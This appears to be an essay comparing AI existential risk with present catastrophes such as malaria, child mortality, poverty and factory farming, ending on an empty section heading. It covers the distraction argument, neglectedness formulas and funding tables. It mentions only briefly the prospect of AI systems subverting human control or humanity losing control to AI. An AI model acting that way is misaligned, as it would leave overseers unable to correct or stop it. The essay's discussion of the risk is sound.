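# AI risk, present moral catastrophes, and the world without AGI

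## The two questions and the terms they use

Existential risk from advanced AI is the chance that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently leave humanity with only a small part of the future it could have had. Philosophers and computer scientists have written about this danger for years, and since 2023 many leading AI researchers and the heads of several large AI companies have publicly expressed the same concern. Some critics think discussion of AI risk draws attention, money and talented people away from present harms. Others think it wrongly describes a world without artificial general intelligence (AGI) as safe. AGI is roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, and a world without it would still have wars, pandemics, poverty and death from old age.

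These complaints raise two separate questions. The question of priorities is how to divide limited attention and resources today. The question of the baseline is which future to compare AI risk with, since not building AGI also has consequences.

Someone can find the current toll of malaria and the lack of money to fight it indefensible and also think AI risk is large, so an answer to one question doesn't settle the other. Malaria killed 634,000 people in 2025, including 464,000 children under five, according to World Health Organization figures that allAfrica (2026) published. Funding to fight it came to $3.55 billion, or 38% of the need, leaving a gap of nearly $6 billion. Funding was about the same in 2015, according to ABC News' *Malaria cases and deaths rose in 2025 as funding gaps persisted* (2026). The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge money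 to effective charities, and pledged 10% of his own income for life, according to his publisher, Hachette Book Group. Ord also puts the existential risk from AI this century at about 10%. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he broke that figure into a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future.

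One can also think that AGI is dangerous and that a world without it would be worse. Bostrom (2026) takes roughly this position in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considering the interests of people now alive. A reader who agrees still doesn't know whether the next million dollars should go to mosquito nets or AI safety research, because that depends on what the extra money would change. If AI risk is large but nobody knows how to reduce it, the money may do more good against malaria. Safety research may be the better use if the risk is small but cheap to reduce. The baseline question instead compares the whole course of events with and without AGI, however little influence any one donor has over which happens.

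### Two meanings of "present harms"

People who ask for more attention to present harms often mean the harms of AI already in use, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, fraud and lost jobs. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan describe how the Dutch tax authority relied on risk profiles from AI systems, wrongly accused families of fraud and demanded large repayments. Tens of thousands of families fell into poverty. Brauner and Chan also describe a health system that meant to allocate care by need but whose algorithm used the cost of care as a stand-in. Because less money had historically been spent on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them.

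Other present harms, such as malaria, have little to do with AI. The Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) projects 4.8 million deaths of children under five in 2025, which would be the first rise in a generation, and notes that the world already has the tools to prevent the vast majority of child deaths. Factory farming is another such harm for anyone who gives much weight to animal suffering. A present moral catastrophe is a very large, continuing harm that people cause or could prevent, whether or not it involves AI.

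The two kinds of harm compete with AI risk in different ways. Algorithmic bias and AI risk compete for the same fairly small pool of legislators' time, press coverage and researchers who understand AI. They may also share causes, in which case one remedy can address both. Brauner and Chan favour independent audits of AI laboratories, since auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day catch a system that subverts human control. Such audits don't help prevent malaria, which competes with AI risk, as it does with everything else, for charitable money, public budgets and people's careers. Malaria also raises the harder question of how anyone can justify spending on a catastrophe that may never come while another is killing children every day.

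Most of the public debate has been about the harms of today's AI. The deeper philosophical challenge concerns poverty, disease and the treatment of animals, and a reply to one objection may not answer the other. Even if talk of extinction takes nothing away from work on biased algorithms, a donor who funds AI safety might still owe that money to children at risk of malaria.

### How the quarrel became public

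The quarrel reached a wide public in spring 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The letter, which had 27,565 signatories by 5 May, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It mentioned propaganda and the automation of jobs alongside the loss of control over civilisation and nonhuman minds that might replace people.

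The research that the letter cites for these dangers includes a 2021 paper on the harms of language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Four of the researchers who wrote that paper objected to the letter on 31 March. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They argued that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms of AI, such as exploited workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. This is overstated, since the letter does recommend watermarking and liability for harm caused by AI, but they are right that it doesn't address exploited workers or stolen data.

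On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023) put the number of signatories at more than 350. The statement was kept short in the hope of opening up discussion, because, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement does not mention present AI harms, but the press release calls it crucial to address them.

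*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) appeared the next day in reply. It pointed out that the COVID-19 pandemic was still going on, that Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. These dangers would exist even if nobody had ever trained a language model, and the reply asked whether extinction from AI was equally pressing. It argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

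In late June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and likened them to a magician's sleight of hand (quoted in Price, *Big bang, low bar*, 2024). According to the summary in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), they also thought that such talk feeds a race between nations and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. The claim that discussion of AI risk diverts attention from present AI harms is now called the distraction argument. Price, a philosopher who had signed the pause letter, answered that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He added that sound regulation must address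 near and distant dangers together. Price and the editors disagreed about how to govern AI, which is a separate question from how much anyone should spend on AI safety while malaria goes underfunded.

### AGI and existential risk

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, weights them equally, and adapts the tests psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The paper's standard is lower than the definition above because it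 leaves out specialised, economically valuable know-how. A system could in principle score 100% and still be unable to do a patent lawyer's job.

Not everyone thinks such definitions are worth having. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the well-educated-adult standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. The choice of definition can decide whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems of 2025 fail the well-educated-adult standard, because it requires parity across the full range of abilities and theirs were very uneven. The exact threshold matters less for the two questions here. Bostrom declines to set one for either AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because his argument does not depend on where it falls.

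The scores from 2025 are already out of date. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and it does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it. Methods for controlling these systems are still imperfect, so the people who must decide whether to build AGI, and which other problems to neglect in the meantime, are probably alive now.

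The usual definition of existential risk, which comes from Bostrom, covers extinction and any other outcome that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Critics use a version of it too. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a news release about a paper by academic ethicists, attributes it to "doomsayers". In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), Ord gives the example of a Nazi regime that lasted a thousand years and then perhaps a million. People would survive under it, but the disaster might still be irrevocable.

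Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for extinction, since most of the argument over AI is about that. The narrower sense is easier to apply, but the wider one is better for this subject because it includes lasting tyranny, which could arise with or without AGI and so belongs in the comparison between those futures. Swoboda and colleagues rightly note that people on both sides cause confusion by using "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Malaria, for example, kills hundreds of thousands of people a year and is a catastrophe by any ordinary measure, yet it does not threaten the survival of humanity.

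### The baseline, and whose interests count

A baseline is the course of events with which someone compares a choice. For AI risk, it is civilisation without AGI. Bostrom argues that there is no "risk-free baseline". By his count, 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and these deaths would continue without superintelligence. Price says of risk management in general that when people cannot avoid a choice, doing nothing is one of the options and needs the same scrutiny as the rest. Ord put existential risk from all sources this century at one in six, and AI's 10% makes up more than half of that. The rest, the background risk, would not disappear if nobody built AGI.

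The world of 2026 is a poor baseline because the world will keep changing even without AGI. Medicine may improve, weapons may get worse, and governments may become freer or more repressive. "Without AGI" can also mean either that AGI is never built or that it is built later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think building superintelligence now would almost certainly lead to doom, propose a treaty of unlimited duration against it. Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. People who favour a delay have to show that the extra safety is worth the deaths and dangers of the waiting period, while those who favour a permanent ban have to justify giving up whatever good AGI could ever do.

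The comparison also depends on whose interests count. Person-affecting views count only the interests of existing people, while impersonal views also count those of people whose existence depends on what the living decide. Suppose a fifty-year delay to AGI would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On an impersonal view, the delay could be well worth it, because the lower risk protects every generation that might follow. On a person-affecting view, it looks much harder to justify, since a large share of the people alive today would die during the wait and could gain nothing from a safer AGI.

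These views do not match the two sides of the public quarrel neatly. Gebru and colleagues trace the fear of powerful AI to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Some people do come to the fear that way. But an AI catastrophe in the next twenty years would kill people who are alive now, so people who hold a person-affecting view also have good reason to worry about it. Work on malaria is partly for people who do not exist yet, since the children under five whom the disease threatens in 2040 have not been born yet.

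## What counts as a present moral catastrophe

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, uses "moral catastrophe" to mean serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility. The harm must be closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience. Williams has in mind about a million victims a year, roughly the rate at which the Nazis murdered Jews during the Holocaust, or some other wrong of comparable weight. Responsibility must extend well beyond a few leaders. On this account, Americans who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced share the blame for slavery, as does anyone who failed to oppose it as actively as they should have.

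Williams uses "material catastrophe" for what happens to the victims of a harm and "moral catastrophe" for what happens to its perpetrators. Slavery was a material catastrophe for the people enslaved and a moral one for the society that practised it. An earthquake that killed a million people would be only a material catastrophe, unless someone had neglected a duty to prepare for it. The looser definition given earlier requires only that people cause the harm or could prevent it, whoever is at fault. It is more useful for deciding where money should go, because a donor can find out whether a harm is preventable without first settling who is to blame. Williams needs the stricter definition because the paper is about guilt, particularly guilt that a society doesn't know it has.

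### The argument from past societies

Williams argues inductively from the record of earlier societies. Many crusaders, inquisitors, colonisers and slave owners seem to have been sincerely proud of the terrible things they did. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Hundreds of generations have believed they had the right values, and nearly all of them had severe blind spots, so ours probably does too. If some generation eventually gets everything right, its parents will most likely have got nearly everything right. Williams's own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted, so his generation is unlikely to be that one.

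The argument assumes that there are moral facts for a society to be wrong about, and Williams addresses it to readers who agree. Much of it still works without that assumption, because a society can also fail badly by the values it already professes. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) says the weaker premise is that the present resembles the past, though it adds that it would be arrogant to suppose that people now have complete moral knowledge. Societies that have abolished slavery and judicial torture surely still make moral mistakes, but the remaining ones could be smaller than those they have corrected. This narrower doubt is harder to dismiss, because we can't tell from history alone that a mistake with a million victims a year is still going on.

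It is also unclear how many past wrongdoers were really ignorant. Williams, who is not a historian, says only that his impression is that they were sincere. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues that such people often chose not to know what they could easily have found out. *Culture and Responsibility* replies that social position can hide the evidence. For example, Aristotle's aristocratic life may have kept him from seeing what enslaved people were capable of. A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog raises the opposite difficulty about the slave traders Edward Colston and John Hawkins, which is to explain how they could do anything so awful if they knew that slavery was wrong.

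If many of them did know, history gives more support to the idea of catastrophes that people see and tolerate than to that of catastrophes nobody sees. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's signs that later generations will condemn a practice also fit tolerated catastrophes better. People have already heard the arguments against the practice, its defenders appeal to tradition or necessity, and its supporters avoid uncomfortable facts. Oxfam's *What will future generations condemn us for?* lists Appiah's leading candidates as prisons, the institutional care of old people, industrial meat production and damage to the environment, none of which is hidden.

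### The argument from many possible mistakes

Williams also has a disjunctive argument, which doesn't depend on history. Even if all of a reader's favourite political causes triumphed, the resulting society could still be wrong about who has moral standing, what harms people, which promises bind them, how to share wealth, how to punish, whom to rescue, or what it owes to future generations. Most of these mistakes can be made in either direction. A country can punish too harshly or too leniently, and it can fight too many foreign wars or fail to rescue people from tyrants.

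If there are *n* independent ways to be catastrophically wrong, each with probability *p*, the chance of being wrong in at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Williams gives the example of someone who is 95% confident that each of fifteen practices is acceptable. The chance that all fifteen are acceptable is 0.95^15, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of at least one catastrophe. Williams considers this conservative, since a full list would be much longer and some practices would deserve more than a 5% chance of being catastrophic.

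The 5% is only an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it. At 1% each, fifteen practices give a 14% chance of catastrophe, and it would take 69 of them to pass one half. The length of the list also depends on how finely someone divides the issues. The result depends just as much on whether the errors are independent. If all fifteen came from one underlying fault, so that either all of them occurred or none did, the chance of at least one would be 5%. If each error excluded all the others, it would be 75%. Williams points out that some errors do exclude each other, which raises the figure, but *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead’s writing on Bayesian Ethics* describes the moral errors of the past as widespread and correlated, which lowers it. Correlation would also mean that a society with one great blind spot probably has several. The 54% is therefore not a reliable estimate, but Williams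 is right that someone can be fairly sure each practice is acceptable without being fairly sure that all of them are.

One item on Williams's list is that people may be badly wrong about what they owe to their successors, because choices made today could decide whether humanity spreads to the stars or dies out within a few centuries. The paper's example is a natural disaster, but extinction through AI would be just as great a loss to the future. So on Williams's account, neglecting existential risk is a possible moral catastrophe, alongside neglecting the poor.

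### Preparing for an unknown wrong

People can sometimes hedge against a moral mistake, as when someone who isn't sure whether animals matter stops eating them. But hedging fails when a mistake in either direction would be dangerous, and protecting against one catastrophe uses resources that could have helped prevent another. People also can't hedge against an error that nobody has thought of. Williams therefore proposes preparing for moral catastrophe in general, by learning faster and making it easier to change course.

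Learning here requires more than moral philosophy. If it is wrong to kill self-aware animals needlessly, people still have to discover that dolphins are self-aware, that certain nets kill them, and that there are other ways to feed everyone. Then fishermen or legislators have to accept all this. To make it easier to change course, Williams recommends saving money for moral emergencies, building towns that would still work without private cars, and writing laws that expire unless someone renews them. The Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861, is a warning against making laws hard to change. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery, but the states never ratified it.

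Philosophical Disquisitions objects that if moral error is possible everywhere, these remedies may be wrong too. An open market in moral ideas may spread bad ones, and a society that can reform quickly can also be quick to follow a fanatic, which is one reason to have a rigid constitution. The post recommends keeping a few near-certainties, such as the priority of reducing suffering over increasing joy. Williams concedes part of this and accepts that harsh measures might later need reversing.

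The objection is weak against laws with expiry dates, which impose little burden and are easy to undo. It is much stronger against the "war-scale" sacrifices that Williams also considers, such as less privacy, more austere lives, and a medical system that does less to prolong the lives of old and dying people. People alive now would bear these sacrifices for victims nobody can yet identify. Critics of spending on AI risk make a similar complaint.

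### Child deaths and extreme poverty

WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) puts the number of under-fives who died in 2024 at about 4.9 million, of whom 2.3 million were newborns. Proven, low-cost measures and good health care could have prevented most of these deaths. The gap in risk between countries is also too large to put down to bad luck. Parrou and Kraus (2026), in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*, calculate that a boy born in Chad's capital is 39 times more likely to die before five than one born in Oslo.

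The deaths are easily serious and numerous enough for Williams's definition, but it is less clear that people in rich countries are responsible for them, because most do nothing to cause them. Williams lists the failure to help the very poor among the possible catastrophes and cites the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that the rich have a duty to give. Someone who thinks that morality forbids harming strangers but doesn't require rescuing them will say that the deaths are tragic but that no one has done wrong. The deaths clearly count under the looser definition, since people could prevent them. Some cases fall between causing harm and failing to help. A government that has paid for a clinic's medicines for years and then stops without warning has arguably done something worse than never helping, because patients and local officials had come to depend on it.

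That case became practical when aid cuts began in 2025. UNICEF's *The Child Survival Dividend* says two decades of investment helped reduce yearly under-five deaths from 10.1 million to 4.9 million. It argues that aid cuts, debt and small domestic budgets are now dismantling the systems behind that progress. It is much harder to say how many children the cuts have killed. The United Nations estimates for 2024 predate them. The Gates Foundation's figure of 4.8 million deaths in 2025 is a projection, and the rise it reports is from a 2024 estimate lower than the UN's, so its 2025 figure isn't directly comparable with the UN's for 2024. Any death toll for the cuts has to come from a model, because it compares what happened with what would have happened if the aid had continued. Modellers also have to assume how much of the gap other donors and national governments fill.

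Even the 4.9 million figure is an estimate, because many of the countries where most child deaths occur don't register every death. Statisticians combine surveys, censuses and whatever registration data exist. WHO warns that one year's estimates are not directly comparable with the next, since new data and methods change the whole series. The broad trend is not in doubt, though. One child in 11 died before age five in 1990, compared with one in 27 in 2024.

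Poverty figures depend even more on the method. The World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people lived in extreme poverty in 2024, now defined as living on less than $3 a day. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains that raising the line from $2.15 in June 2025 added 125 million people to the total without making anyone poorer. In March 2026, the World Bank reported that a new survey from Pakistan had added 21 million to the estimate for its region. Countries without a usable survey get a predicted value. The latest figure, 811 million for 2026, is a projection from economic forecasts, down from about 2.3 billion in 1990 according to the World Bank's *Poverty* page. These revisions can be larger than a year's real change, but hundreds of millions of people are extremely poor by any of these measures.

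### Farmed animals

Whether factory farming is a moral catastrophe depends mainly on how much animals matter. Responsibility is easier to assign than it is for child deaths, because people breed, confine and kill the animals deliberately, and most consumers pay for it. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. Williams calculates that if a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrong of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is equivalent to killing a million people, which meets the threshold.

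In *Overwhelming Evil*, Brown applies similar reasoning to the whole world. People kill about seventy billion land animals a year for food, and perhaps more than a trillion aquatic ones. Brown compares this with the roughly thirty million people who died in the genocides of the twentieth century, and concludes that the treatment of animals is the greatest evil humans now commit. If each animal's life counts for a hundredth of a human life, the land animals killed each year are equivalent to 700 million people, about 23 times the genocide total. At that weighting, Brown's claim that the difference is "orders of magnitude" holds only if aquatic animals are counted too.

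The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact weight given to an animal's death. Seventy billion animal deaths would outweigh 4.9 million child deaths as long as one animal's death counted for more than about a fourteen-thousandth of a child's. But the conclusion doesn't hold for someone who thinks that chickens have no moral standing, since no number of chicken deaths would then count for anything. Deaths are also a crude measure of suffering, because an animal that lives in pain for a year and one that lives in pain for a week count the same in the totals.

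These animal figures are secondary estimates, and the one for fish is especially rough because fishery statistics generally record catches by weight. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* says around a trillion animals die in factory farms each year. That doesn't fit well with Brown's numbers, in which nearly all of the trillion are aquatic animals killed for food, whether farmed or caught in the wild. The land animal figures are the safer basis for an argument about factory farming.

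Brown argues that anyone who takes on a moral project should deal with much greater evils before lesser ones, and so should put farmed animals ahead of poverty, racism or disease. Brown makes an exception for a threat to all life on the planet, such as an approaching meteor. Brown doesn't discuss AI in the essay, but a reader who believed AGI was such a threat could accept the principle and still work on AI safety first.

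### Ageing and wild animals

Most people regard death from old age as a misfortune, since nobody inflicts it and nobody can yet prevent it. Williams nonetheless mentions it in a footnote, citing Bostrom's remark that a one-year delay in finding a cure for ageing would lead to more deaths than Canada has people. If research could bring a cure forward and societies neglected that research, the neglect might be a moral catastrophe even though ageing itself is not. But while people already know what works against malaria, someone must first show that more money would speed up a cure for ageing, because a society isn't guilty of withholding money that would have made no difference.

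Wild animals starve, catch parasites and eat one another in enormous numbers, mostly without human involvement. People have good reason to stop malaria even though a parasite causes it, so the lack of human involvement doesn't by itself rule out counting wild animals' suffering. Most of it is excluded for now because nobody knows how to relieve it on a large scale without causing worse harm. If ecologists learned how, it would meet the looser definition for anyone who thinks that animals count. Whether leaving it alone was wrong would then depend on the same question about duties to rescue that child deaths raise.

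### Harm that is certain and harm that may never come

Malaria will certainly kill a great many children next year, while AGI may never kill anyone. Many people feel that this difference should decide where help goes first, partly because a child with a fever in a clinic is a particular person with a claim on the doctor's help, whereas the victims of a future disaster are hypothetical.

This contrast is less sharp than it looks. Someone who pays for mosquito nets never finds out which child would have died without one. The nets slightly lower the risk for many children, and the number of lives saved is predictable only because there are so many children. Consistently favouring identified victims would also lead to more deaths. Suppose a clinic can either save one dying child or vaccinate a thousand healthy ones, each of whom has a 1 in 500 chance of dying of the disease. Vaccination would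 save two children on average. Parents who didn't yet know which child would fall ill would choose vaccination.

A better reason to treat AI risk differently is that an AI catastrophe either happens or it doesn't. If the thousand children's risks are independent, vaccinating them has about an 86% chance of saving at least one life, and vaccinating a million such children is practically certain to save many. On most estimates, any one donation to AI safety will most likely change nothing, so a donor who wants to be confident of having helped somebody should prefer malaria vaccination. But the danger being all-or-nothing also makes it worse for the potential victims, since nobody would be left to recover. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse if we count only people alive now, but far worse if we also count the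 generations who would otherwise have followed.

The evidence differs too. Statisticians estimate child mortality from millions of births and deaths, while Ord's 10% for AI is one informed person's judgement about something that has never happened, so the figure is uncertain. The true risk could as easily be higher as lower.

Exposing people to a risk can be wrong even when the harm never comes, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. Suppose that reckless development of AGI carried a 1% chance of killing eight billion people this century. That would be 80 million expected deaths, or an average of 800,000 a year, which is close to Williams's threshold. If expected deaths count the same as actual ones, this recklessness would be a present moral catastrophe, and AI companies and the governments that permit it would share the blame. Someone who counts only actual victims would not go that far,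 but could still condemn the recklessness, just as drunk driving is illegal even when nobody is hurt.

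## What neglect means, and how money and people are divided

People who work on malaria, farmed animals and AI safety all call their cause neglected. They can all be right, because the word has three meanings. A problem may get little money in total, it may get little for its size, or an extra dollar spent on it may do an unusual amount of good. Donors need to know the last of these when deciding where to give.

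Suppose a foundation is choosing which of three diseases to fund. A rare parasite kills 2,000 people a year, and the world spends $10 million a year fighting it. A degenerative brain disease kills a million people a year and gets $1 billion. A common infection with a good vaccine kills 200,000 and gets $2 billion. The parasite has by far the smallest budget, but the brain disease gets the least money per death, at $1,000, compared with $5,000 for the parasite and $10,000 for the infection.

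The foundation also has to ask what more money would achieve. Doctors have no treatment for the brain disease, so spending 1% more on it, or $10 million, might prevent only 0.01% of the deaths. That would save 100 people at $100,000 each. Another 1% for the parasite, or $100,000, might prevent 0.1% of the deaths and save two people at $50,000 each. Many children still haven't had the vaccine for the infection, so another 1%, or $20 million, might prevent 2% of the deaths and save 4,000 people at $5,000 each. The infection already has the largest budget and the most spending per death, yet an extra dollar spent on it would save twenty times as many lives as a dollar spent on the brain disease.

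### The formula

Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, usually compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, turns these into an equation. It credits the original idea to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the movement's largest funder.

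good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

80,000 Hours calls the three ratios scale, solvability and neglectedness. When they are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. For the infection, solving 1% of the problem saves 2,000 lives, a 1% increase in resources solves 2% of the problem, and an extra million dollars increases resources by 0.05%. Multiplying 2,000 by 2 by 0.05 gives 200 lives per million dollars, or $5,000 per life, as before. The same million would increase the budget for the parasite by 10%, which is why problems with small budgets score high on neglectedness.

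The equation alone doesn't show how quickly returns fall as a field grows. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that in a field of many separate problems, the benefits tend to rise with the logarithm of the resources, because people solve the cheap and valuable problems first and each later success costs more. Let *R* be the money going to a problem and *S* the good done by solving all of it. If the share solved is *a* ln *R* + *b*, where *a* measures how solvable the problem is and *b* is a constant, the total good done is *S*(*a* ln *R* + *b*). The value of one more dollar is the slope of that curve, *Sa*/*R*.

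If two problems are equally solvable, the value of the next dollar is proportional to scale divided by current spending. A problem with ten times the funding has to be ten times as big for the next dollar to do as much good. In that case, spending relative to scale is a good guide to where to give, but it fails for the three diseases because some are much easier to fight than others.

Cotton-Barratt offers this as a first approximation. One piece of evidence is that new drug approvals in the United States have grown only linearly while resources for drug development have grown exponentially. This fits logarithmic returns, although other causes may have contributed. The rule fails at the very start and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but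 with its square root in new ones. If benefits follow a square root, then after a field's funding grows a hundredfold, the next dollar does a tenth as much good as before, compared with a hundredth under the logarithmic rule. AI safety is a young field, so the logarithmic rule may exaggerate how much its recent growth has used up the best opportunities.

### Objections to the formula

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the equation is true whatever anyone puts in the middle, because the terms cancel. One could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in a fantasy novel. This is correct but not very damaging, because splitting a quantity into parts is useful whenever the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The objection does show that low spending isn't evidence of anything without a further claim about diminishing returns,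 which people often leave out. As an example, the essay reports that people have repeatedly dismissed climate change simply because it is "not very neglected".

A more serious objection is that some work, such as eradicating a disease, yields most of its value only when it is finished. According to the essay, making AI safe may be another example. If success takes a fixed amount of work, every hour counts equally, no matter how many people have already contributed.

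But nobody knows in advance how much work AI safety will take, so returns still diminish. Suppose a solution is equally likely to cost between $100 million and $1 billion, between $1 billion and $10 billion, or between $10 billion and $100 billion in total. Judged from the outset, raising total spending from $100 million to $200 million increases the chance of success by about 10 percentage points, while raising it from $10 billion to $10.1 billion adds only about 0.14 points. Cotton-Barratt argues more generally that the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty are roughly logarithmic.

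Returns can also rise. *Against neglectedness* notes that a field may need years of groundwork before anyone can tell which projects are worth doing. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a students' side project that prepared software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, trains several cohorts of around 100 people every year, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Later donors to AI safety had many more trained researchers to fund. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase in very small fields and inside single organisations, but thinks they normally diminish across a whole problem.

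Some problems get little money because little can be done about them. According to 80,000 Hours, ageing plays a part in almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and very few institutes work on its causes. Many scientists think those causes are too hard to tackle at present, which is a sensible reason to spend the money elsewhere. Low spending is a better sign that more money would do good when other people have a bad reason for it, such as not caring about whoever would benefit. 80,000 Hours puts future generations in this group, and advocates for farmed animals would say the same of chickens. But someone who thinks chickens don't matter won't agree that the reason is bad, so the dispute is again about values.

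The totals can mislead too. *Against neglectedness* checked a list of 76 British animal charities and found only four that seemed to focus on factory farming, so a large budget for "animal welfare" may do little for most of the animals people keep. Money spent by opposing campaigns is also added together in a problem's total, even if the campaigns cancel each other out. The result also depends on how broadly someone defines the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that "malaria" will look like a better use of money than "global health" because malaria is one of the best parts of global health to work on.

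### The newest figures

No single set of accounts covers AI safety, global health and farmed animals, so the figures below count different things. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists eleven philanthropic funders of AI safety, with estimates of their giving. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts staff at more than a hundred organisations in full-time equivalents, so two people working half time count as one. For *State of the Movement 2024*, Driscoll (2025) surveyed organisations that work for animals farmed or caught for food. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports the grants of GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective health programmes in poor countries, and 80,000 Hours gives a rough figure for government aid of every kind.

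| Area | Yearly spending | Full-time staff | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | About $550 million in 2025; about $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | About 1,100 in 2025 (600 technical, 500 in policy, advocacy and other work) | Money: philanthropic funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, with some double counting. Staff: *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, including company and government teams |
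| AI companies' own safety work | No firm total | About 110 of the 1,100 | Staff whom the same analysis lists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta |
| Development aid | Under $200 billion | Unknown | Aid from all countries for all purposes, of which health is only a part (80,000 Hours) |
| Malaria | $3.55 billion in 2025 | Unknown | World Health Organization figure for malaria funding |
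| GiveWell | $418 million in 2025; probably about $1 billion or more in 2026 | 79 researchers in 2026 | Grants from all its donors, including Coefficient Giving (GiveWell) |
| Farmed-animal advocacy | $259.6 million | At least 2,280 | 211 organisations in their latest full financial year as of late 2024; leaves out grantmakers, companies and work for pets (Driscoll) |

The staff figure for animal advocacy is a minimum, because Driscoll reports only how many organisations fall into each size band. It includes anyone who works at least half time, even at organisations that also work on other causes. Farmed-animal advocacy may therefore employ more people than AI safety on much less money. Its funding total also depends on the definition. 80,000 Hours estimates philanthropic funding for ending factory farming at about $400 million a year, well above what the surveyed organisations reported.

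By total budget, farmed animals are the most neglected of the three causes. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that AI safety received about $9 million in 2017, roughly a sixtieth of the 2025 figure. If the bulletin's forecast for 2026 is right, AI safety funding will have more than tripled in a year. The next dollar would then do about 31% as much good as in 2025 if returns are logarithmic, or about 55% as much if they follow a square root. Both percentages assume that the problem has not become larger or easier to solve.

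The order changes when funding is compared with the size of each problem. Malaria receives about $5,600 for each death from the disease. Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk implies an average of eight million expected deaths a year this century, so philanthropic funding in 2025 came to about $70 for each. If the risk is 1%, the figure is about $700. AI safety received less per expected death than malaria unless the risk this century is below about 0.12%. With the funding expected in 2026, that threshold rises to about 0.4%. Farmed-animal advocacy receives well under a cent for each land animal killed for food.

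These ratios don't measure what the next dollar would achieve. Someone who thinks AI safety is almost impossible to solve can accept the $70 figure and still give to malaria programs, just as the foundation was right not to fund work on the brain disease.

### What AI companies spend

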